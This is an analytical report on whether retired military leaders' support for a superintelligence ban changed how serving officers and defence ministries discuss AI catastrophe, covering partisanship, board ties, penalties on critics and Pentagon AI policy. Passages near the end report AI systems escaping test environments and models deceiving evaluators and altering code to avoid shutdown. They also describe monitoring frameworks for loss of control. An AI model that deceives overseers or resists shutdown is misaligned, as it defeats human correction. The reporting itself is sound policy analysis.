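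Mullen has not always kept quiet, though. In June 2020 he wrote in The Atlantic that it had sickened him to see security forces clear protesters from Lafayette Square, beside the White House, before Trump walked through it. Although Mullen could reply that he endorsed nobody and was trying to keep the armed forces out of politics, officers who support Trump may remember the article as an attack on him.

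Surveys give the professional argument some support. The Ronald Reagan Institute's annual defence survey of Americans found that the share with a great deal of confidence in the military fell from 70% in 2018 to 45% in late 2021. In the 2022 survey, about six in ten said that politicised military leadership had lowered their confidence. But the question was not specifically about retired officers, and the fall also followed the chaotic withdrawal from Afghanistan, so retired officers' endorsements may have caused little of it.

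Some letters have given officers a more direct reason to distrust retired leaders, by showing that even a long list of generals can be wrong. In May 2021, 124 retired generals and admirals signed a letter suggesting that Joe Biden had not fairly won the presidency, a claim that courts had repeatedly rejected.

The Statement on Superintelligence avoids much of this objection. It supports no candidate, and its signatories include both Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser. O'Brien (2025) reports in *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak* that the organisers wanted Bannon and Glenn Beck in order to appeal to Trump's movement. He also reports that Trump's White House staff were meanwhile trying to reduce limits on AI development. The statement therefore opposes the government's policy without taking either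 party's side, but a cautious colonel may be as wary of the first as of the second.

The best reply is that officers already accept retired leaders opposing government policy. In 2025, sixteen retired four-star generals did so when they asked Congress to save a radar aircraft from cancellation. An officer who rejects Mullen's signature as political would have to explain how it differs from that request.

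The statement's national security signatories, however, have mostly center-left ties. Mullen, Rice and Jon Wolfsthal all served under Obama, although Mullen first became chairman under George W. Bush, and Des Browne is a Labour politician. A retired general or defense secretary whom Republicans trust would better answer the charge of partisanship than another Obama official. Leaders who want to move faster can also face this charge. Robert Dees, who fears dependence on AI companies more than AI itself, chaired Ben Carson's campaign for the 2016 Republican presidential nomination.

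### Who pays them

Retired leaders often join company boards, and technology companies have good reasons to want people who know how the government buys things. OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone to its board in June 2024 and put him on its safety and security committee. A year later the Pentagon awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million.

Nakasone's seat on OpenAI's board probably gives him conflicting incentives. The Statement on Superintelligence is aimed at OpenAI and its rivals, and the prohibition it calls for would stop OpenAI from pursuing its main ambition. That gives him a reason to play down loss of control. Warnings about Chinese hackers, however, support spending more on American AI. Even alarm about AI's power can help a developer by making its product sound impressive. O'Brien notes that AI companies sometimes exaggerate what their products can do, which makes the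 products easier to sell.

Nakasone's public emphasis on China fits these incentives fairly well. But he had just spent six years running the NSA and would probably talk about China whoever paid him, so the fit proves little. His seat may also benefit listeners by letting him see safety problems that outsiders can't.

Other retired leaders have ties to companies that profit from AI or defence technology. In 2015 Leon Panetta became a director of Oracle, which now builds data centres for AI developers. Mark Esper became a partner at Red Cell, a firm that starts and invests in companies, including defence suppliers. Keith Alexander, a retired general who led the NSA before Nakasone, joined Amazon's board in 2020, and Amazon has since invested billions of dollars in Anthropic.

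Mullen's known interests are different, and NTI's *Admiral Michael G. Mullen, USN (ret.)* lists no AI company among them. He runs MGM Consulting, which advises unnamed "global clients" on geopolitics and national security. He also sat on the boards of Sprint until 2019 and General Motors until 2018. General Motors bought Cruise, a driverless-car developer, while he was a director, so he has at least had to consider a business built on autonomous machines.

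The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) is a non-profit that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers. Mullen sits on its board, and Browne has been its vice chair. The two best-known retired leaders to sign the statement are therefore colleagues in an organisation devoted to preventing catastrophe. They may have reached their views separately, but an officer has reason to hesitate before treating their warnings as independent.

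| Retired leader | Tie | Likely pull |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Nakasone | Joined OpenAI's board in 2024 | Against a ban; towards warnings about rival countries |
| Keith Alexander | Joined Amazon's board in 2020 | Against a ban; towards wider use of AI |
| Leon Panetta | Joined Oracle's board in 2015 | Against limits that would reduce demand for data centres |
| Mark Esper | Partner in an investment firm | Towards faster military adoption |
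| Mike Mullen | Consulting firm; NTI board | Unclear for the firm; towards concern for NTI |
| Des Browne | NTI vice chair | Towards concern |

A financial tie is a reason to discount only the claims it encourages. A seat on an AI company's board is little reason to dismiss someone's call for a ban, since that person would be arguing against the company's interests. Such a call from Nakasone would be more credible for that reason and might impress officers more than Mullen's signature did, but he doesn't appear to have made one. Money is a better reason to doubt retired leaders who say AI development should speed up than to doubt the few who have asked for a prohibition.

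### Borrowed expertise

A sceptical officer could fairly say that retired leaders have previously vouched for technology they did not understand. Theranos, a Californian company, said it could run hundreds of medical tests on a few drops of blood. Its board included, at various times, former defense secretary William Perry, retired admiral Gary Roughead and retired general James Mattis, who later became defense secretary. The technology did not work as promised, and in 2022 a jury convicted the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors. Mattis had testified that he invested $85,000 of his own money, so he was evidently sincere, but his command experience had not helped him judge whether the blood tests worked.

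Mullen and Browne also depend on other people's technical knowledge, though Mullen has a more technical background than most politicians. He studied operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics, at the Naval Postgraduate School and belongs to the National Academy of Engineering. That background doesn't make him an authority on whether people could control a superintelligence.

The best reply is that Mullen, like Browne, is judging only who should bear the burden of proof. Theranos's directors lent their names to a company that said its product worked, whereas the Statement on Superintelligence leaves the technical question to scientists.

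This reply is limited, because people need some view of the danger before they ask for a ban. Nobody asks for a scientific consensus before a company releases a new spreadsheet program, because nobody thinks it is dangerous. An officer who thinks superintelligence is impossible or easily controlled will think the burden of proof is misplaced, and Mullen's rank gives no reason to think otherwise. The officer would first need to hear from Yoshua Bengio or another scientist.

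### An admiral among celebrities

The other signatories also affect how people see Mullen's signature. O'Brien's report for the Associated Press, which Fortune published on the day of the launch, opens with Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. Mullen is the tenth signatory it names, after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Virgin founder Richard Branson. O'Brien gives half a sentence to Mullen's service under both Republican and Democratic administrations, and a full paragraph to the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt's complaint about "slop junkies" and advertisements.

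Editors made the celebrities even more prominent. Fortune's headline named Harry, Meghan, Bannon and Wozniak as wanting a ban before superintelligence "destroys the world", though the statement lists extinction as only one of several possible concerns. CBS News' *Many big names in group of unlikely allies seeking ban* carried the same report under a calmer headline but also began with the royal couple. An officer who read only the headlines would not have learned that any retired leader had signed.

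Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, saw this breadth as an achievement. He told O'Brien that the argument used to be "the nerds versus the nerds" and that the criticism had now gone "very mainstream". A broad list makes sense if the aim is to show politicians that voters care, and including both Bannon and Rice makes the statement hard to call partisan. But an officer does not gain respect at work by agreeing with Prince Harry about AI, even though Harry served in Afghanistan. The variety of names may therefore make the statement look less serious to the military.

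The Institute's earlier campaign gives officers another reason for doubt. In March 2023 it asked companies to pause the development of more powerful models, and no major company did. The most prominent signatory, Elon Musk, was quietly founding his own AI company at the time. Musk's apparent hypocrisy isn't evidence about Mullen's motives, but it shows why people may suspect a famous name on such a letter.

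Tegmark also said it was important to "stigmatize the race to superintelligence" until the US government steps in. He was talking about companies, but officers who work with those companies, or who think the United States must stay ahead of China, could feel that he wants to stigmatise them too. They may then see Mullen as having joined a campaign against their work, when they needed him to make it acceptable to discuss its dangers.

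An advocacy group's involvement does not always weaken a military message. A campaign group drafted the 1996 landmine letter and paid to publish it, but readers could easily see that every signatory was a retired general or admiral. Nobody seems to have tested whether adding celebrities to a letter about AI reduces the effect of its military signatures. A short letter signed only by retired officers would avoid that risk and show how many of them are willing to sign.

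### Lost clearances and a missing portrait

In October 2020, shortly before the presidential election, 51 former intelligence officials signed a letter about emails said to come from a laptop belonging to Joe Biden's son Hunter. They wrote that the story had the marks of a Russian information operation, but admitted they had no evidence of Russian involvement. Biden cited the letter in a debate to dismiss the story. Prosecutors later used material from the laptop in court.

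On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump ordered the government to revoke any clearances still held by the surviving signatories, who included Panetta and Michael Hayden. The penalty was symbolic for those whose clearances had already lapsed, but others could lose consulting work that required a clearance.

The 2020 letter is a warning for people who sign statements about AI. Its signatories had relevant expertise and stated their uncertainty, but politicians still used their names to support a stronger claim than they had made. Headlines about AI destroying the world similarly attach Mullen's name to a stronger claim than the one he signed. He could reduce that risk by publishing his own reasons.

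The measures against General Mark Milley, who was chairman of the Joint Chiefs from 2019 to 2023, went further. Within hours of Trump's inauguration, the Pentagon removed Milley's portrait from a corridor that displays former chairmen. Later that month, Pete Hegseth withdrew Milley's security detail and clearance. He also asked the inspector general to review Milley's conduct, which could lead to Milley's demotion in retirement. Biden had pardoned Milley on his last morning in office, but a pardon does not prevent an administrative demotion.

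The Pentagon accused Milley of undermining the chain of command during Trump's first term, when Milley telephoned his Chinese counterpart to say that the United States was not about to attack. After retiring, he had also told the journalist Bob Woodward that Trump was a fascist. It is therefore hard to say how much of the punishment was for what he did in uniform rather than what he said afterwards.

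### The case against Mark Kelly

Kelly's case concerns speech alone. In a January 2026 letter of censure, Hegseth accused Kelly of a "sustained pattern of public statements" that called lawful operations illegal and advised troops to refuse orders. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), Hegseth also used the letter to reopen the question of Kelly's retired rank and threaten prosecution if he continued. Kelly could write a rebuttal but could not appeal, and the letter was the only factual basis for the navy's review of his rank.

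A lower rank would mean a smaller pension. Retired pay is usually about 2.5% of basic pay for each year of service, so someone with 25 years receives 62.5%. If a captain's basic pay were $12,000 a month and a commander's $10,000 (invented figures), demotion from captain to commander would cut the monthly pension from $7,500 to $6,250, a loss of $15,000 a year for life.

Legal status affected which of the people in the same video Hegseth could punish. He called the six Democratic members of Congress who appeared in it the "Seditious Six", but ABC News (2026) reported that only Kelly had served long enough to retire from active duty, so he was the only one whose rank and pension Hegseth could threaten. Prosecutors also tried to charge lawmakers over the video but failed to obtain an indictment. Mullen, like Kelly, is a retired officer and could face the same measures, while Browne and Richard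 Danzig could not.

Judge Richard Leon blocked Kelly's punishment on 12 February. To prove unlawful retaliation, Kelly had to show that the Constitution protected his speech, that the government's response would deter "a person of ordinary firmness" from speaking again, and that his speech had caused that response. Leon thought Kelly was likely to succeed on all three. The government found only one earlier case of a retiree punished for speech, an army captain who sent an offensive letter to a general in the 1890s. The court in that case had not considered free speech.

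Hegseth stood by his accusation, writing "Sedition is sedition, 'Captain,'" with Kelly's rank in quotation marks, according to OPB's *Pentagon appeals order blocking Sen. Mark Kelly’s punishment* (2026). At the appeal court's hearing on 7 May, Judge Florence Pan understood the government to be arguing that retirees who want to speak freely should give up their rank and pay. Law360's *Mark Kelly v. Pete Hegseth, et al* reported that the judges appeared likely to split. The court does not appear to have ruled since, so Leon's order remains in place.

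### Do penalties silence anyone?

Kelly thinks the administration wanted to silence retired veterans. After Leon's ruling, he said it had been sending a message to "millions of retired veterans" that it could censure or demote them too, Michigan Public (2026) reported. Former military leaders supporting him told the court that many veterans were already declining to join public debates for fear of reprisal. These leaders have an interest in saying so, and Leon's opinion includes no count of such veterans. But the claim is plausible, and people who have decided to keep quiet are unlikely to say so publicly.

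Some retired leaders have become more willing to speak. In January, 41 former military leaders and a veterans' foundation filed a brief supporting Kelly. Protect Democracy's *Corrected Brief of Amici Curiae Former Service Secretaries, Retired Senior Military Officers* (2026), filed in April, had 73 signatories, according to States United. Hayden signed the March 2026 letter on Anthropic more than a year after Trump's order against him. These people may be unusually brave, though, and by then Leon had shown that a court might protect them.

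Retired leaders who warn about superintelligence probably face little threat. The administration has punished people who criticised the president, helped his opponent or told troops that they could refuse orders, and Mullen did none of these things by signing. But AI is not an entirely safe subject. In August 2026 Judge Rita Lin found that the Pentagon had illegally blacklisted Anthropic, which had refused to drop limits on military uses of its models. She wrote that national security is no "blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics" (quoted in Ahmadi, 2026, *Judge Says Pentagon Illegally Blacklisted Anthropic*). A retired general who urged officers not to use a particular AI system could be at much greater risk than one who signs a general statement.

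Penalties could also make warnings more convincing, since listeners may believe someone who takes a serious risk to speak. Mullen signed nine months after Trump had punished the signatories of the 2020 letter, so he must have known that signing could lead to punishment. However, officers will credit him with courage only if they think he was in danger, and nothing suggests that he was. If the administration did punish a retired leader for a warning about AI, some officers would find the warning more sincere. Others would see it as part of a quarrel with Trump, and it would lose the advantage of being nonpartisan.

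The effect on serving officers is probably larger. They can see what happened to Milley, who had held the highest rank in the armed forces, and they are easier to punish than he was. Hegseth said the review of Kelly's rank "sends real signals". Even officers who don't think AI is a forbidden subject may keep quiet about its risks if they conclude that public disagreement with the administration is dangerous and that its AI policy favours speed.

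A victory for Kelly would do little for serving officers, because Leon's reasoning protects only retirees. Even if retired leaders became completely free to warn about AI, serving officers who agreed with them aloud would face the same risk as before.

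## Have serving officers and defence ministries become readier to discuss AI catastrophe?

Defence institutions discuss very advanced AI more openly than they did in 2023, but they seldom discuss the possibility that it will kill millions of people or escape human control. American law now requires some of the most senior serving officers to study AGI. But Pentagon policy treats delay as the greater danger, and the most urgent official warning of mid-2026 was about hackers. The order of events suggests that better models, company warnings and members of Congress did more to change the discussion than Mike Mullen or Des Browne.

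### Superintelligence in Marine Corps journals

Two articles from Marine Corps University Press show how the tone has changed. Ben Zweibelson, who wrote both, was by 2023 a retired army infantry officer working as a civilian at US Space Command. He was never a general, and he no longer faced a promotion board, though as a Defense Department civilian he still had superiors to please.

In *Part I*, Zweibelson (2023) asked what would happen if a "singleton" took over a country's defence. This is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a single decision-maker at the highest level of human organisation, which could be a superintelligent machine. Zweibelson thought such a machine was probably "decades if not centuries away". He called the idea that AI might overturn human warfare "a radical, likely absurd notion", but noted that the New York Times had dismissed powered flight shortly before the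 Wright brothers took off, which suggests he expected some readers to scoff. He also complained that there was "no serious military debate" on the subject.

By February 2026, Zweibelson was much less apologetic. In *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026), he expected AI to exceed human abilities within a decade. He recalled that policymakers used to greet the idea with "eye rolls", and that until recently military experts could "chortle and snort" at AI futurists. He now mocked people who think AI will remain a controllable tool, calling them "boomers", and said their argument keeps shrinking.

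The eye rolls are some of the most direct evidence that the subject carried a professional stigma, but they are one man's recollection, and he has a reason to exaggerate how badly others neglected it. The stigma did not keep the subject out of an official journal, since Marine Corps University Press had published him on superintelligence in 2023.

The 2026 article opens with an imaginary history in which an American AGI cures diseases, makes nearly everyone rich and asks for control of the country's defences. It takes over on 27 May 2030. Within twelve hours a Chinese AGI responds, and the two systems destroy each other along with almost all advanced technology. Neither attacks people directly, but civilisation falls back to a seventeenth-century level.

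Zweibelson argues that engineers grow AI models rather than build them. A mechanic can find the part that made a car's brakes fail, but nobody can point to the numbers inside a model that made it crash a car. He expects current methods of correcting AI to fail once a system's workings become incomprehensible.

He wants the "Free World" to win the race to AGI and avoid the existential risks of winning it, and does not conclude that anyone should stop. This probably makes the article easier for officers to accept, because it presents catastrophe as a problem for the side that gets there first, and few officers want their own side to lose the race. The article is much less useful to an officer who agrees with Mullen that governments should prohibit superintelligence.

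### Does anyone cite the retired leaders?

Zweibelson was telling a military audience to take seriously something it used to laugh at, so he had good reason to quote a retired commander. Instead, he introduces the debate by citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Soares, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Yudkowsky and Soares's book appeared only a month before Mullen signed the Statement on Superintelligence, so Zweibelson was following the debate around the time Mullen signed.

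No serving officer or official is known to have cited Mullen or Browne on superintelligence. The Pentagon's AI strategy, the president's memorandum on AI in national security and the law on studying AGI name no retired leader, but official directives rarely cite anyone. Citations may well exist in war college papers, service journals and congressional testimony, which would need a systematic search.

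A researcher could compare American war college papers from the classes of 2025 and 2026, counting how many discuss AGI, loss of control or extinction and noting whom they cite. Classes generally graduate in June, so the class of 2025 finished before Mullen signed, while the class of 2026 wrote most of its papers after he signed but before the AI incidents of that summer.

An increase from one class to the next could mean that Mullen helped, or that students had started using better models. The citations would be more informative. If the 2026 papers cited Hinton and Bengio but never Mullen, there would be no visible sign that he had made it safer for officers to raise the subject. The search would still miss seminar discussions and papers that the colleges don't release.

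### Congress orders the vice chiefs to study AGI

The clearest change in the United States came from Congress. In a bill dated 31 July 2025, Senator Mike Rounds proposed that the Pentagon set up an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee (U.S. Senate, *S2604*, 2025). This was almost twelve weeks before the launch of the Statement on Superintelligence. The bill as introduced already put the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs on the committee.

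Lawmakers added a version of the proposal to the annual defence act, which became law that December. They renamed the panel the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, though DefenseScoop still described it by its earlier subject in *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025). The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs co-chair the committee, and its members include the second-ranking officers of the army, navy, air force, Marine Corps and Space Force.

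AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) requires the committee to prepare a policy for AI more advanced than anything that exists, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence", and to assess whether people could override such systems. An officer working for the committee can therefore raise loss of control as part of the job, much as the navy's reporting guidelines let pilots report strange objects as a matter of routine.

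The law does not mention extinction or mass death. It calls for guardrails that keep "appropriate human decision making" only "to the extent practical", and two of the committee's six tasks are about what America's adversaries might do. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Senator Jim Banks asked Hegseth for a briefing on the committee and suggested that it focus on competition with China.

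Basumallik and colleagues also question how much the committee will do. It has no staff or budget, and it might meet only three or four times before its report is due. Busy vice chiefs could leave the work to subordinates, who might write a report that satisfies Congress but avoids the hardest disagreements. On 30 June 2026, three months after the deadline for creating the committee, there was no public sign that it existed.

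The committee must send Congress an unclassified report by 31 January 2027 and publish it. The report will be the best chance so far to see whether the services' top officers will discuss losing control of AI, or only the danger that China will build AGI first. An amendment drafted for the U.S. House (2026) in June would go further and make preparing for AGI a permanent duty of the Pentagon's AI chief.

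### Speed is official policy

Hegseth set out the department's priorities on 9 January 2026 in the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), which ranks the risks of moving too slowly above those of "imperfect alignment". Alignment means making an AI system's aims match what people intend, and it is a central concern of researchers who fear catastrophe. Hegseth therefore acknowledged their problem, but he did not mention AGI, loss of control or mass death, and "imperfect alignment" could mean anything from a biased chatbot to a system that deceives its operators.

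He instructs the department to put the newest models into use within 30 days of their public release, and he lists testing and evaluation among the possible "blockers" it must clear away. A board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that is not in law. He tells staff to weigh risks as if the country were at war. One of the strategy's first seven projects would develop AI agents to help with everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes.

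In another part of the same defence act, Congress gave the Pentagon much longer to check its AI, with the first assessments of major systems not due until January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the requirement covers only systems with at least 500 users a year and leaves out those still in research. An experimental model with twenty users would therefore not be assessed, even if it were the Pentagon's most capable. If a military AI system did resist control, it could easily be one that was exempt from assessment.

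In a speech, Hegseth promised a "wartime approach to people and policies that block this progress", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Because that approach covers people as well as policies, a colonel who asks for another six months of testing might be risking a career, even if no colleague thinks AI catastrophe is a silly subject. The navy's AI strategy repeats the department's ranking of the risks, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*.

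Congress's auditors found that the Pentagon office overseeing the responsible use of military AI had filled three of its ten positions by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

On 5 June 2026 Donald Trump applied similar priorities to the intelligence agencies as well as the armed forces in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a memorandum from Joe Biden's administration. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the change as a decisive shift from putting cautious governance first to putting speed first.

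The memorandum can still help an officer who wants to raise concerns about loss of control. It requires AI systems to be controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". An officer could ask whether a new system meets the president's requirement without mentioning extinction. Agencies must also give priority to research on controllability.

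Trump was at least as concerned about companies' control over AI. After the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, he ordered agencies to ensure that, if troops rely on a system, no company can disable or substantially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects soldiers from losing a tool mid-operation. It could also slow the response to a dangerous model, because a developer that discovered its model was deceiving users would need permission to switch it off.

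The memorandum's definition of an AI incident has a similar gap. It covers malfunctions, attacks, lost data and degraded performance, but does not clearly cover a system that performs well while pursuing its own aims.

### Nuclear launch and hackers

The Senate Armed Services Committee's July 2026 language on nuclear launch addresses a catastrophe caused by an error in a military system rather than by an AI that escapes its makers. The senators were defending a rule that governments had already accepted, so their vote is little evidence of whether superintelligence has become easier to discuss. As Shanahan has argued, such a rule also does little about AI errors that occur before the final decision.

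Both chambers' drafts of the next defence act would also change the policy on autonomous weapons. The House version would require procedures to identify which commander authorised, supervised or could stop the use of force, and the Senate version is more detailed. Basumallik and colleagues mention another provision in the drafts, on reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities inside the Pentagon, which could matter more here. If it became law and covered systems that disobey or deceive, officers would have a reporting procedure like the navy's.

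The most urgent official warning of mid-2026 was about hacking. In June the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in a rare joint statement that AI was rapidly making attacks faster and more sophisticated. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. Gizmodo's article *Top Intel Agencies Say AI-Driven Cyber Catastrophes Are Imminent* has a stronger headline than the passages it quotes from the officials, which warn of "major operational and financial crises" and call cyber risk "a core business risk".

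They advised repairing software faster, restricting access to important systems and using AI for defence. None of this depends on believing that AI could escape control. Earlier that month Trump had signed an executive order that encourages developers to give the government 30 days' access to advanced models before release, down from 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The order's text in the Federal Register (2026) is also mainly about protecting computer systems and American technology from attack and theft.

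Serving officials will evidently speak in alarming terms about AI when the threat is a person misusing it, and they did not need a retired leader to make that subject respectable.

### All AI becomes "Super Intelligence"

In September 2026, an order from Trump made the American government's language about AI harder to interpret. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) tells federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allows. The new term covers exactly the same technologies, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026), so it can refer to a program that sorts invoices.

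The Pentagon's AI office became the Super Intelligence Office in November. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, explains that the change marks no technological milestone. Trump's staff suggested that the new name would help speed up the technology. At the White House event for the executive order, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

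Counting how often officers mention superintelligence would no longer show how open they are to discussing catastrophe, because the new name would sharply increase the count even if nobody discussed catastrophe. Quotations from Mullen could also be misread, because in the department's vocabulary an officer who supports prohibiting superintelligence seems to want to abolish every AI program the armed forces have.

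### Britain used the language first

British officials were discussing catastrophe well before Browne published his proposal. In November 2023 the government persuaded 27 other countries, including the United States and China, to sign the Bletchley Declaration, which referred to possible "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models. The AI Security Institute published its report on loss of control in December 2025, also before Browne's proposal.

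The government has not adopted the ban he asked for, and the Ministry of Defence does not appear to have answered him publicly. Most official British discussion of AI catastrophe has come from the civilian side of government, including a government institute that has covered loss of control. The ministry has published little on that subject, and its Strategic Defence Review of 2025 treated AI mainly as something for the forces to adopt more quickly.

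Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, made the strongest statement by a serving security leader in December 2026. Her predecessor, Richard Moore, had called for an AI slowdown earlier that year, so this is the most likely case of a retired leader making it easier for a serving one to speak. But Metreweli had little need of his example, since the head of MI6 doesn't have to worry about promotion and reads secret intelligence about AI. Both may have been reacting to the same AI models.

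### What could have caused the change?

A cause has to come before its effect, which rules out some explanations. The table sets the main events in order.

| Date | Event | Main danger | Probable spur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Zweibelson's first article | Superintelligence | Bostrom's work |
| July 2025 | Rounds's bill on AGI | AGI, including an enemy's | Advances in AI and rivalry with China |
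| October 2025 | Mullen and Browne sign the Statement on Superintelligence | Superintelligence | Scientists' warnings, at least for Browne |
| December 2025 | The AGI committee becomes law | AGI, including an enemy's | Rounds's bill |
| January 2026 | The Pentagon's AI strategy | Falling behind rivals | The administration's policy |
| February 2026 | Zweibelson's second article | AGI and extinction | Better models and new books on AI |
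| June 2026 | Trump's memorandum | Slow adoption and dependence on companies | The quarrel with Anthropic |
| June 2026 | The Five Eyes statement | Cyberattacks | New models that excel at hacking |
| July 2026 | The Senate committee's language on nuclear launch | AI in nuclear command | An existing policy |
| July and August 2026 | AI systems break out of test environments | Loss of control | |
| December 2026 | Metreweli's speech | Catastrophic risks and cyberattacks | Unclear |

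Better models explain a good deal of the change. In about three years, Zweibelson's estimate fell from decades or centuries to ten years or less. He supports the new estimate with test results, such as a model's score of about 44% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 74% by November. Officers can also now see for themselves that AI has improved. According to The Decoder, the Pentagon's chatbot platform had 1.5 million daily users in June 2026, up from 80,000 at its launch six months earlier. The June figure is about half of the department's workforce. But daily use could also make AI seem harmless, since most people who ask a chatbot to shorten a memo never see it do anything alarming.

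Company warnings best explain the alarm about hacking. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would give only selected organisations access to its Mythos model because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Five Eyes agencies' statement on the same danger followed about two months later. The link is weaker for loss of control, because company heads had been warning of extinction since 2023 without any visible effect on Pentagon policy.

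The escapes from test environments seem like the kind of evidence that would persuade an officer, because they actually happened. But they came too late to explain Zweibelson's articles, the AGI committee, the president's memorandum or the Five Eyes statement. Before that summer, specialists had also begun to describe loss of control in military terms. In IST's *Q&A* (2026), published in February, researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology, which later ran the anonymous survey, proposed tracking loss of control through "indications and warning", the method intelligence analysts use to spot an attack in preparation.

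Their scale has five levels. At the third, an AI system is causing serious trouble but people can still intervene, and at the fourth they may no longer be able to. An officer who has spent years watching for signs of a missile launch would recognise the approach. The researchers also say that, in research settings, models have already deceived evaluators and altered code to avoid shutdown.

It is too early to know how the summer's incidents affected serving officers' willingness to discuss AI catastrophe. They did not obviously change the views of the Pentagon's leaders. Emil Michael made his remark about the "doom loop" in September, after the escapes, and the order on "Super Intelligence" followed later that month.

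Political leaders have both encouraged and discouraged discussion of AI catastrophe. Rounds and his colleagues gave senior officers a legal duty to think about AGI, while Trump and Hegseth made clear that they want speed. Officers can now discuss AGI as a prize or as a Chinese weapon with support from both Congress and the Pentagon. They have less support for saying that America's own AI might escape control, and saying that nobody should build AGI contradicts Pentagon policy.

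Mullen's signature came too late to have prompted the first official steps on AGI, and nothing that followed clearly depends on it. It may still have had an effect. If it gave officers someone to quote, there should be quotations, but none has turned up so far. It might also have convinced officers that their colleagues were worried too, which could have made them readier to talk without mentioning his name. Only the officers could say whether that happened, and nobody seems to have asked them.
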